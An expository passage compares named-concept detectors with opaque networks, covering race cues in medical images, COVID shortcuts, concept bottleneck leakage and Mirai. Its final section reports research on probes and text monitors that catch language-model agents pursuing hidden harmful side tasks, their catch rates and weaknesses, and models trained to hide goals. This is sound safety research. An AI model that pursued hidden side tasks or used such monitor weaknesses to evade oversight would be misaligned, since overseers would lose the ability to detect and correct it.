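In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues got much weaker results from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on videos from Stanford and tested it there and at Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. The AUC for race was 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.60 on Cedars-Sinai patients.

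The team suspected that the networks were recognising other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. To test this, they changed the mix of men and women in the training data. When the proportion of men was the same among White and non-White patients, the AUC for race was 0.57. As they made the White group more male and the non-White group more female, it rose towards 0.84, about how well a network could recognise sex. Doing the same with age raised the AUC for race towards 0.85. A simple statistical model given only the patients' other illnesses scored 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai network.

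Duffy and colleagues also argue that the race cue is not genuine because it transferred poorly between hospitals. This argument is weaker, because the AUC for sex, which has known effects on the heart, also fell, from 0.93 to 0.85. The main difference is that the race signal was already weak before the transfer.

The experiment shows how a network can appear to detect race when it is detecting something else, but it doesn't explain the chest X-ray results. In those X-rays, age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race far less well than the images did. In magnetic resonance images of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race well after the heart had been removed from the picture, and did worse when the picture was cropped tightly around the heart. The heart may contain less of the signal than the rest of the chest. The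 networks responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artifacts.

### Whether disease detectors use the cue

By May 2024, US regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. If such devices can recognise race, they might also use it in their diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues thought disease models appeared to do so, partly because a probe could predict race from the activations of a network trained only to detect disease.

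*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed why that evidence isn't enough. A successful probe shows that information about race is available in the network, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose a network computes two numbers, z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b, where a measures signs of disease and b tracks race. A probe can recover race exactly by subtracting z₂ from z₁, which gives 2b. But if the network bases its diagnosis on the sum, which is 2a, race has no effect on the diagnosis.

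To examine a known disparity, the team then set a detector's threshold so that it wrongly labelled 20% of abnormal X-rays across all patients as having no finding. For Black patients the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. But Black patients in these collections are younger on average and have different rates of disease. When the team resampled the test images to even out these differences, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%. Some smaller differences remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Most of the original gap in missed illness therefore seems to come from the mix of patients in the test set rather than from the detector recognising race and acting on it.

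Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured dependence more directly. A foundation model is a large network trained for general use, and its activations can serve as the input to many simple classifiers. Kim and colleagues estimated the part of the activations X that a linear formula could predict from a characteristic such as race, and subtracted it to get X′. They then retrained the disease classifier:

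dependence = AUROC with X − AUROC with X′

They did this for 24 characteristics, ten X-ray findings and six models, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR.

| Characteristic | How well a probe detects it (AUROC) | Loss when its linear signal is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to detect but affected the classifiers by far the most. Race was easy to detect but had almost no effect on them. Their AUROC still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, so removing the race signal would do little to make them fairer.

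Kim and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in the measurement. The subtraction removed only the linear part of the signal, and a more flexible probe could still detect race with an AUROC of 0.91. In a second test, with a nonlinear removal method, the characteristics kept the same order of importance, with race and sex still near the bottom. But both tests used simple classifiers on top of fixed activations, and a network trained end to end on disease labels could make more use of race.

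A network trained this way can also contain much less information about race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained disease detectors on MIMIC-CXR using one frontal X-ray per patient. A probe on their activations detected race with an AUROC of 0.64, far below the 0.97 or more of models trained to detect race. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the probe's AUROC on CheXpert from 0.623 to 0.593 and left disease detection almost unchanged (0.742 and 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the probe's AUROC further, to 0.566, but disease detection also fell, to 0.696. On MIMIC-CXR, neither method changed the race signal much.

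### Attempts to name the cue

Some of the race signal may be unrelated to the patient's body. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether the signal could lie in the counts of pixels at each shade of grey, which contain no shapes. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts were enough to identify race. They also cite a 2024 paper by William Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the view from which an X-ray is taken, contribute a great deal to race detection.

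This identifies part of the cue. An X-ray machine's settings affect the whole image, which would help explain why a network can detect race from almost any part of it. If sicker patients are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and the share of such patients differs between racial groups, a network could use the type of X-ray to predict race. The explanation is probably incomplete, since networks also detected race within a single hospital and with a single type of machine.

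Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to get a description automatically. Their system takes two sets of X-rays, A and B, and looks for statements that fit one better than the other. A language model looks at 20 images from each set, along with written captions, and proposes differences. A second model then scores each proposal c on all the images:

score = average fit of c to the images in A − average fit of c to the images in B

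The system uses its best proposals to guide further rounds. The team applied it to X-rays that a race classifier had confidently labelled as White or Asian. For the White group, it proposed differences such as the position of a port for delivering drugs into a vein. For the Asian group, seven of the top ten differences described normal results, such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that race detection depends largely on medical practice and other non-biological factors.

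Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. On test sets with a known difference, the system's first answer scored 47% overall and 23% on the hard cases. More importantly, the system can only propose differences a language model can describe, so it would miss an unnamed cue even if the classifier relied on nothing else. A port or a breathing tube also can't explain how models recognised race in high-pass images with no visible structures. The descriptions identify real or apparent differences between the two groups of patients, but nobody tested whether the classifier used them.

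### Learning from patients' pain

A cue that radiologists cannot name can also be medically useful. Glocker and colleagues mention the prediction of pain from knee X-rays as an example of deep learning discovering a previously unknown association.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients, even when radiologists judge their arthritis to be equally severe. The additional pain may come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or the usual measure of severity, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, may miss something inside the knee. The grade runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in White British populations.

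In 2021, researchers tested the second explanation by training a network to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist had given. They used knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had arthritis or were at high risk of it, and kept 1,295 of these people aside for testing. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, with lower numbers meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than other patients. The researchers then fitted the equation

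pain score = constant + g × group + s × severity

where group marks whether the patient is Black and the size of g is the gap that severity leaves unexplained. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, the gap shrank from 10.6 to 9.7 points. With the network's prediction, it shrank to 6.1.

| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
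|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

This was possible because the network was trained on pain, so it could use anything in the image that correlates with pain, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would instead learn to ignore anything that doesn't affect the grade, including features that radiologists overlook.

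The researchers checked whether the network had just found a better way to combine familiar features. Radiologists had also scored the knees on 18 other features, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint. All 19 measures together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but controlling for them didn't weaken the link between those predictions and pain. The network had been trained to predict these measures as a secondary task, which helped it learn medically relevant patterns. Unlike a model built on named concepts, though, it didn't have to base its pain prediction on them.

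Two results suggest that the network didn't explain the racial gap in pain only by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them, although networks can recognise race from X-rays. First, it predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. Second, when it was trained without any Black patients, and so couldn't learn a link between being Black and pain, it still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse data explained 4.9 times as much. The further improvement could come from painful conditions that are more common in Black patients, but recognising race could account for some of it.

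The network predicts any one patient's pain poorly. It explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers also couldn't say what it had found. A map of one knee showed that it responded to the area around the joint, which is medically plausible, but not which feature of that area mattered. A surgeon who saw a high score and a low grade would know that something in the X-ray tends to go with pain, but not what it was or whether an operation would remove it.

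### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data to find out how the networks detected it. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any difference between the two sources to tell COVID-19 patients from the others, much as file compression had separated real from fake pictures in the image-forensics datasets.

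The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks did no better. Networks trained on the Spanish data, where both classes came from the same region, also did much worse on the American set.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image regions that most affected the model's predictions. They also trained a separate network to alter X-rays so that negative ones looked positive and positive ones looked negative. Both methods highlighted the lungs, where real signs of COVID-19 appear, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. When the team swapped these markers between images, a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same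 size did. Moving the collarbones to the top of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

People can name all of these shortcuts, and any doctor can then see that they are irrelevant. Another is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes how detectors of collapsed lungs can learn to look for the tube, and so find patients who have already been treated. Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that respond to a single property of an image, and found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset. It found no such differences in three datasets that medical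 professionals had compiled.

### Which cues held up on outside data

| Cue | Outside test | Result at the original source | Result on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in chest X-rays | Other X-ray collections | AUC 0.97–0.99 | AUC 0.91–0.98 |
| Pain in knee X-rays | Each of five study sites in turn, left out of training | 43% of racial gap explained | 31% of racial gap explained |
| COVID-19 in chest X-rays | Hospitals in another country | High performance | Half of the performance lost |

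The knee network had the easiest outside test, because all five sites belonged to one study. At the new sites, it explained far more of the racial gap in pain than the radiologists' grade, which explained 7%. Its developers say it still needs testing on independent populations.

The race cue was the most durable of the three, although doctors would least want a diagnosis to depend on it. Good results at a new hospital show that a cue is still present there, but not that it is a sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about the performance their COVID-19 detectors retained. The difference in patient positioning also appeared in the Spanish data, so some of the correct verdicts in Valencia may have depended on shoulder position.

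## Medical image models restricted to named concepts

A concept-only detector can use only what its list of named concepts covers, whereas the networks that detected race and pain could use anything in an X-ray that helped. This restriction is the strictest way to require human-readable reasons, so any loss of accuracy should be clearest here.

### Concepts that define the grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard design. One network, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores c, and a second network, f, computes the label y from those scores:

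c = g(x), then y = f(c)

For a knee X-ray, the concepts c might be scores for bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the prediction y would be the severity of arthritis. The image can affect y only through c, which is the bottleneck. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can change it and see how the prediction changes.

Koh and colleagues trained such models in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the concept values people recorded. In sequential training, it learns from the scores g produces. In joint training, both networks learn together, so g's scores can change to improve f's predictions. They compared these models with a standard network that doesn't use concepts and with a multitask network, which learns to predict the concepts but doesn't have to base its label on them.

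The researchers used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The knee errors are root-mean-square errors in the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 3 here because the researchers merged the two lowest grades.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
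| Concepts only, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concepts only, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays because radiologists assign the grade by assessing these same features. The X-ray contains little information about the grade beyond the ten concepts, so I(Y;C) is close to I(Y;X), the upper limit set by the data-processing inequality. That wouldn't hold for a label that no checklist defines, such as the patient's pain. A network predicted pain better than the grade did.

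The concept models did slightly better than the standard network, probably because the concept labels gave them more to learn from. The multitask network had the same labels without the restriction and did about as well. The sequential model trained on a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it.

Koh and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain this, for a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. With d input values, k concepts, and noise of variance s² in the label and t² in the concepts, the avoidable error of an independent concept model, relative to that of a standard model, is at most

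((k/d) × s² + t²) / (s² + t²)

With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.11 / 1.1, or a tenth. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the ratio rises to about half. A short list of concepts that people can measure reliably therefore makes learning much easier, if the list is complete.

Named concepts also gave the models some protection against relying on the background to identify a bird. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the concept models. Concepts such as wing colour apply to many species, so they had appeared against many backgrounds in training. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit might not hold for another list of concepts or another kind of change.

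### When the list is incomplete

Most medical datasets have no concept labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add concepts to a network that somebody has already trained. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, and find the direction v in the network's activations that best separates the two groups. If h(x) stands for the activations for image x, the concept's score is

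(h(x) · v) / |v|²

A weighted sum of these scores then gives the diagnosis. When the concepts aren't enough, the team adds a residual, a second weighted sum that uses all the activations:

y = f(c) + r(h(x))

They train r last and keep f fixed, so r learns information that the concepts don't capture. The table shows results for two collections of skin lesion images, which use eight concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", and for CIFAR-100, a set of everyday pictures in 100 classes.

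| Images | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |

The concept models, which used eight concepts, roughly matched the original network on HAM10000, a set of skin lesions the network had trained on. On ISIC, a set that was new to the network, their AUROC was 0.085 lower than the network's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the concept models match the network on both sets, which is not true of ISIC.

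The residual recovers most of the accuracy but makes the explanation incomplete. For example, if a positive total means "malignant", concepts contributing −1.0 and a residual contributing +2.5 produce a malignant prediction, even though the concepts alone point to a benign lesion. The team found that the residual mostly corrected mistakes and did not change confident predictions, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Because the two contributions are separate numbers, a clinic could flag every case in which they have opposite signs.

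Editing a concept also becomes less reliable. If a doctor sets "blue-whitish veil" to zero, the residual may still respond to the veil in the image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids such side channels and uses an unrestricted network as a teacher for the step from concepts to label. A teacher can help a model use its concept scores better but can't add information the scores lack.

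### Leakage through the concept scores

A model with no residual can still use unnamed cues if its concept scores are decimals. Suppose a lesion's border is regular or irregular, its texture is type A or type B, and all four combinations are equally common. Only the texture, which nobody has named, determines whether the lesion is malignant. The model's one concept is "irregular border".

| Border | Texture | Score for "irregular border" | Diagnosis |
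|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A | 0.10 | Benign |
| Regular | B | 0.12 | Malignant |
| Irregular | A | 0.88 | Benign |
| Irregular | B | 0.90 | Malignant |

When the concept's score is rounded to yes or no, it is always correct but doesn't help with diagnosis, so a verdict based on it would be right half the time. But a second network that uses the exact scores can learn that 0.12 and 0.90 mean "malignant", and then it is always right. A doctor who reads "irregular border: 0.90, malignant" will wrongly think the border was the reason.

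This is called leakage, and researchers measure it as I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the model's score for a concept, C is the concept's true value, and Y is the diagnosis. In the example, the true value carries no information about the diagnosis and the score carries one bit, so the leakage is one bit.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues produced the effect with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the resulting small differences in the scores revealed enough about each digit's shape to help the second network.

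Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test, the label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no properties were present, but the model had concepts for only two. When only one of those two is present, the label depends on the third. This happens in half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones, so a quarter of all positive–negative pairs are tied, and the highest possible AUC from the two properties alone is 1 − 0.25/2, or 0.875. Mahinpei and colleagues' jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two named properties also encoded the third.

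Rounding the scores is the obvious remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that on data whose concepts are unrelated to the label, rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should. Rounding may not be enough when the list of concepts is long, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal of information about an image.

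High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts mean what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in a network's activations. On CIFAR-100, models with named concepts did about as well as models with the same number of random directions. A low leakage score isn't conclusive evidence either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

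*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is often worth having, because concept lists are almost always incomplete and few people will use a model that is much less accurate. A strict model with only 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were nearly as accurate.

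The leaky model needed special training that penalised the errors it made after its own concept scores were replaced with the true values. This taught it to use the named concepts, so correcting them still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five inputs each model weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of the five with the strict model, about as many as two strict models shared with each other (4.45).

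That comparison covers only the largest weights. The unnamed numbers raised accuracy by 26 points, so for many birds the named concepts alone would have given the wrong species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model offers the same partial explanation and is wrong more often. This is a good argument if the user mainly wants the right answer, but it is weaker if the user has to check the answer, because the named concepts don't support many of the correct answers.

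### Medical comparisons from 2026

Recent medical papers report anything from a large gain in accuracy to a large loss. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents models that diagnose conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure. *Interpretable polyp classification* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that sorts growths in the colon into three types. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that grades arthritis from measurements of the joint.

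| Task | Named inputs | Named inputs only | Comparison network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 11 concepts | 0.797 and 0.736 (two versions) | 0.683 | Rafferty and colleagues |
| Colon growths, F1 | 62 concepts | 95.2% | 95.0% | Ji and colleagues |
| Colon growths, AUC | 62 concepts | 98.6% | 99.1% | Ji and colleagues |
| Knee arthritis grade, AUC | 50 measurements | 0.805 | 0.902 (also receives the measurements) | Irfan and colleagues |

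The gain on chest X-rays probably comes from extra training labels. Rafferty and colleagues used phrase lists to extract both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same radiology reports. This gave the concept models 11 extra labels per X-ray, and some of these, such as "infection" and "pneumonitis", come close to restating a diagnosis. Training a multitask network like the one Koh and colleagues used would show how much of the gain came from the labels.

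The two concept models in that study use identical concept scores, so the difference between 0.797 and 0.736 comes from how they turn scores into diagnoses. The weaker one uses a decision tree. The stronger one starts from the diseases and estimates how likely each is to produce a finding:

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − l) × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Here l is the chance that the finding appears without any listed disease, and there is one value of a for each disease the patient has. For example, if l is 0.05, and pneumonia produces a cloudy area with probability 0.6 and heart failure with probability 0.3, then a patient with both diseases shows one with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 73%. A radiologist specified which diseases can cause which findings, and the model uses Bayes' rule to infer diseases from findings. A loss of accuracy may come from a poor way of combining the concepts, even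 if the concepts are adequate.

On colon growths, the two models were about equally accurate, but the test used only 508 images, and the 95% interval for the difference in F1 runs from −2.6 to +3.1 points. A vision-language model, not a doctor, scored each image for phrases such as "pale whitish surface", and the concept model learned to imitate those scores. When Ji and colleagues removed this training and left 62 numbers with no assigned meaning, F1 was still 92.9%. This shows that 62 numbers are enough to classify these images, but it does not establish that 62 clinical concepts would be enough.

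Both models may also have had a shortcut for distinguishing one type of growth from the other two. Images of that type measured 1,280 × 720 pixels and the rest measured 1,920 × 1,080, but the team resized them all to 512 × 512. Resizing by different factors can leave different traces in the images. Image size similarly revealed which images were fake in Grommelt and colleagues' experiments.

Irfan and colleagues' result is the most surprising, because they predicted the same kind of grade on which Koh and colleagues found no loss. Their measurements cover joint narrowing, bony growths and hardened bone, the three features that define the grade. But they had expert annotations for only 400 to 500 images per feature, and some of the measurements were poor, with an AUC of 0.61 for detecting hardened bone. The complete system, which also takes the X-ray as input, still scored 0.854 when the team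 set all the measurements to zero, so it was getting information from the image that the measurements lacked. Most of the loss probably comes from measuring the named features badly, rather than from features that have no name.

Sometimes one named feature accounts for nearly all of a model's accuracy. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) predicted whether lung nodules were malignant. Models that used radiologists' concepts and the nodule's size scored higher than classifiers that used the network's full activations, but size alone did about as well as those models.

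### Mirai and the difference between left and right

Another approach is to try to name the cue that a working network relies on. Mirai, trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) describe how they accidentally found a clue to how it does this. Mirai needs images of both breasts, so when they had images of only one, they used mirrored copies for the other. Mirai predicted low risk every time. They then mirrored images from complete examinations, and it again predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. Mirai was evidently relying on differences between the two breasts.

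The team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this cue. It keeps Mirai's first stage, which converts each image into a grid of learned features, and replaces the rest with a subtraction that measures how much the left and right breasts' features differ at each location. The risk score is the average of the largest differences from the two standard views. The model also draws a box around the tissue that produced the score.

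| Risk period | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC | Share of Mirai's advantage over guessing that AsymMirai kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 76% |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so at one year the asymmetry model achieves 0.29 / 0.34, or about 85%, of Mirai's improvement over guessing. The losses are small but statistically significant. The asymmetry model's scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Mirai must also use other information that has not been named.

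AsymMirai's explanations are only partly in named concepts. It can show where the breasts differ, but it measures the difference in Mirai's learned features, which have no names. The location still lets a radiologist catch some mistakes. In one of AsymMirai's false alarms, an implant was missing from one of the images, and in another, the breast was badly positioned. Mirai rated the first woman as low risk, but it also rated the second as high risk, and its score alone did not reveal the problem.

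Donnelly and colleagues also found that AsymMirai was much more accurate when it highlighted the same tissue in successive examinations, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 among 183 patients. This group had a low cancer rate, and only five of the patients in the five-year analysis developed cancer, so the figure needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

Some independent evidence suggests that asymmetry is a real warning sign. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) estimated a woman's age from each breast separately. In two datasets, the two estimates differed more in women who later developed cancer than in women who did not, though the result was only just significant in one of them.

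Mirai's full set of cues doesn't work equally well on all images. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* tested it on Mexican women using the C-index, a measure like the AUC that also accounts for when each cancer appeared. Mirai scored 0.63 overall and 0.55 on images from one make of scanner, where the 95% interval (0.4 to 0.7) includes chance. Running AsymMirai on the same images would show whether the asymmetry cue loses less accuracy than the other cues.

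### Sex in retinal photographs

Eye doctors can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Their letter was about another team's search for visible differences. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a similar network that clinicians built using 84,743 photographs, without writing code. Its AUC was 0.93, and its accuracy was 86.5% on photographs from the same source and 78.6% on 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

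The network seems to rely heavily on the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that provides the sharpest vision. In the hospital photographs, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with foveal disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the network lost almost half of its advantage over guessing in the diseased eyes. However, patients with foveal disease may also differ from the others in age or in the quality of their photographs.

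*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* mapped the regions that influenced networks' classifications of people with retinal damage from diabetes. For women, the maps highlighted the macula, the central area that contains the fovea. For men, they highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels farther out.

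These results show which parts of the image matter, but not which features of those parts. A doctor who knows that the fovea matters still doesn't know whether to look at its shape, its colour or something else. The results also don't include a figure comparable to the 76% to 85% that AsymMirai kept. Getting one would require describing the features in words and then measuring how well doctors, or a simple classifier, could use them on the same photographs as the network.

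## Language models: detecting lies from activations and from text

Much of the evidence about whether a language model is lying is already in words, in the model's answers, its actions and sometimes its written reasoning. The model also computes activations, the lists of numbers between its input and its output, which nobody can read directly. Researchers have built detectors for both kinds of evidence, so they can compare a detector that gives reasons with one that outputs only a score.

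### How probes and text monitors work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, researchers label transcripts as honest or dishonest, run the model over them and save the activations at chosen layers and tokens. They then train a small classifier on the saved activations, leaving the language model unchanged.

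The simplest classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the list h by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

If h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 1) and b = −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability of dishonesty 82%. A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. The last step is to choose a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of honest transcripts exceed. Nobody can say what a weight of 0.8 on the first number means, so the cue the probe uses has no name.

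A text monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript, writes an assessment and then gives a suspicion score, so it is a reason-first detector. It can point to a particular payment or command for a person to look up. It is also expensive to run, because a large model has to process the whole transcript, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model.

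### Training a probe on known falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built probes to look for knowing falsehoods, which avoids the question of whether a model intends to deceive. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false. A misleading but true statement doesn't count unless the model believes it to be false.

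The definition depends on knowing what a model believes, for which the team accepts any of three kinds of evidence:

- **Context.** The transcript clearly contradicts the statement, as when a tool reports a failed test and the model then claims that the test passed.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model gives a different answer when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.
- **Training.** The model learned the fact in training, because it could not have done well there without it.

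Anyone who reads the transcript can identify a knowing falsehood if the context shows that the statement is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues call all other knowing falsehoods introspective, because identifying them requires knowledge of the model.

Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or dishonest, so the word "yes" alone doesn't reveal a lie. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

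They trained four types of probe on activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The table gives the probes' sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters.

| Probe | Tokens used | How it combines the activations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | One, near the end | A weighted sum for each layer, then an average | 25,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | One, near the end | A small network for each layer, then an average | 6.3 million |
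| EFC | The last question and reply | Averages, and how features vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | The last question and reply | A small network that relates tokens and layers to one another | 7.3 million |

At test time, the team usually adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and runs the model twice, once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No." The final score is the difference between the probe's scores on the two runs, so anything in the transcript that raises both equally, such as an unusual topic, cancels out.

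### Agents with a hidden side task

The team then tested the probes on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, each agent had an ordinary task from a user. In some runs, its instructions also contained a harmful side task that the user hadn't asked for. The detector had to flag every step from the moment the agent began the side task.

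The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest text monitors that saw only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. These differences are small, but they are much larger when detectors can flag only 1% of innocent steps. The table shows the share of side-task steps caught on BashArena at that limit.

| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as monitor | Agent's own model as monitor |
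|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

Some of the text monitors' errors come from bunched scores, the same problem that lowered recall when safety classifiers reasoned first. On BashArena, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the top score to between 4.6% and 11.9% of innocent steps. This range includes steps its provider blocked, which the team counted as top scores. As a result, no threshold could keep false alarms to 1%, although Sol's AUROC was above 92% for every agent. Provider safety filters were a bigger problem for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to score about half of the Qwen agent's side-task steps on SHADE-Arena and about 5% of its innocent ones.

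The probes didn't always do better. On SHADE-Arena, at the same 1% limit, Sol caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's side-task steps and the best probe caught 64.5%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest probe caught 45.6% and the two most elaborate ones caught about 30%. For the smallest Qwen model, no probe caught more than 14%. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset, so additional data might improve them further.

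A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two kinds of detector received different information. The text monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor the instructions containing the side task, while the probes used activations from a model that had processed those instructions. The probes' advantage might therefore come from this extra information rather than from a cue that has no name.

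Hiding the instructions from the text monitor is realistic when a model has acquired a harmful goal in training, because no prompt would mention the goal. But the probe would then have to detect a goal that is not written in the model's context, which may be harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with models that had learned to hide a goal.

### The same denial from two models

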